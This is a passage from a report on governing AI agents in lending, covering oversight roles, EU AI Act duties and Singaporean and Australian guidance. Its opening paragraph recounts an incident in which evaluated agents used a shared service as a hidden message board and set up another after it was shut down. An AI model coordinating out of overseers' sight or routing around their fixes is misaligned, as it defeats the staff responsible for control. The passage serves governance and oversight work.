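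*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) applies the argument to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security staff noticed that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness and resumed the evaluations. The staff who led that response didn't know about the message board, and the agents set up another.

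Singh concludes that adding reviewers won't help unless somebody combines their findings and has the authority to keep the work stopped. This is persuasive, but the staff who first saw the message board judged that the evaluation could continue, so better judgement was needed as well as authority. Singh recommends that OpenAI require its safety team to review findings from both research and security staff before work resumes, and record the reasons for any decision to restart.

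A lender should likewise decide in advance who can halt payments, withdraw an agent's access, order a rerun and approve a restart. An IMDA case study of a report-drafting system at the professional services firm PwC Singapore shows how a company can divide related responsibilities. The system's owner is accountable for its responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain and monitor it, and subject specialists approve each report. A lender that copies this arrangement also has to give those specialists enough time to read what they approve.

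### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so it covers much consumer lending. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An AI checker can help these people but can't replace them. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these describe what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can.

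These duties were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A weaker duty, to take measures that support staff's understanding of AI, already applies.

Official guidance published in 2026 accepts AI checkers as part of oversight. IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents among the measures that should complement human approval, and still wants people to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, goes further. It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a person also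 approve those with high stakes, so agents alone can approve moderate-stakes actions. Using several agents gives a lender much less protection, however, when they make the same mistakes.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) sets firmer rules for government bodies in *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of an addendum to its AI standard. These bodies must assign a person to answer for agents' decisions, even in complex multi-agent systems, and a person must either take part in the process or supervise it. The DTA only recommends having an orchestrator oversee the other agents, so having one doesn't satisfy the requirement for human oversight.

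When agents belong to different organisations, no single supervisor has authority over all of them. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact*, which presents research from the Australian AI Safety Institute, advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents start working together. A lender and a credit bureau, for example, would need to decide beforehand who can suspend the exchange if one side's agents start sending wrong figures.
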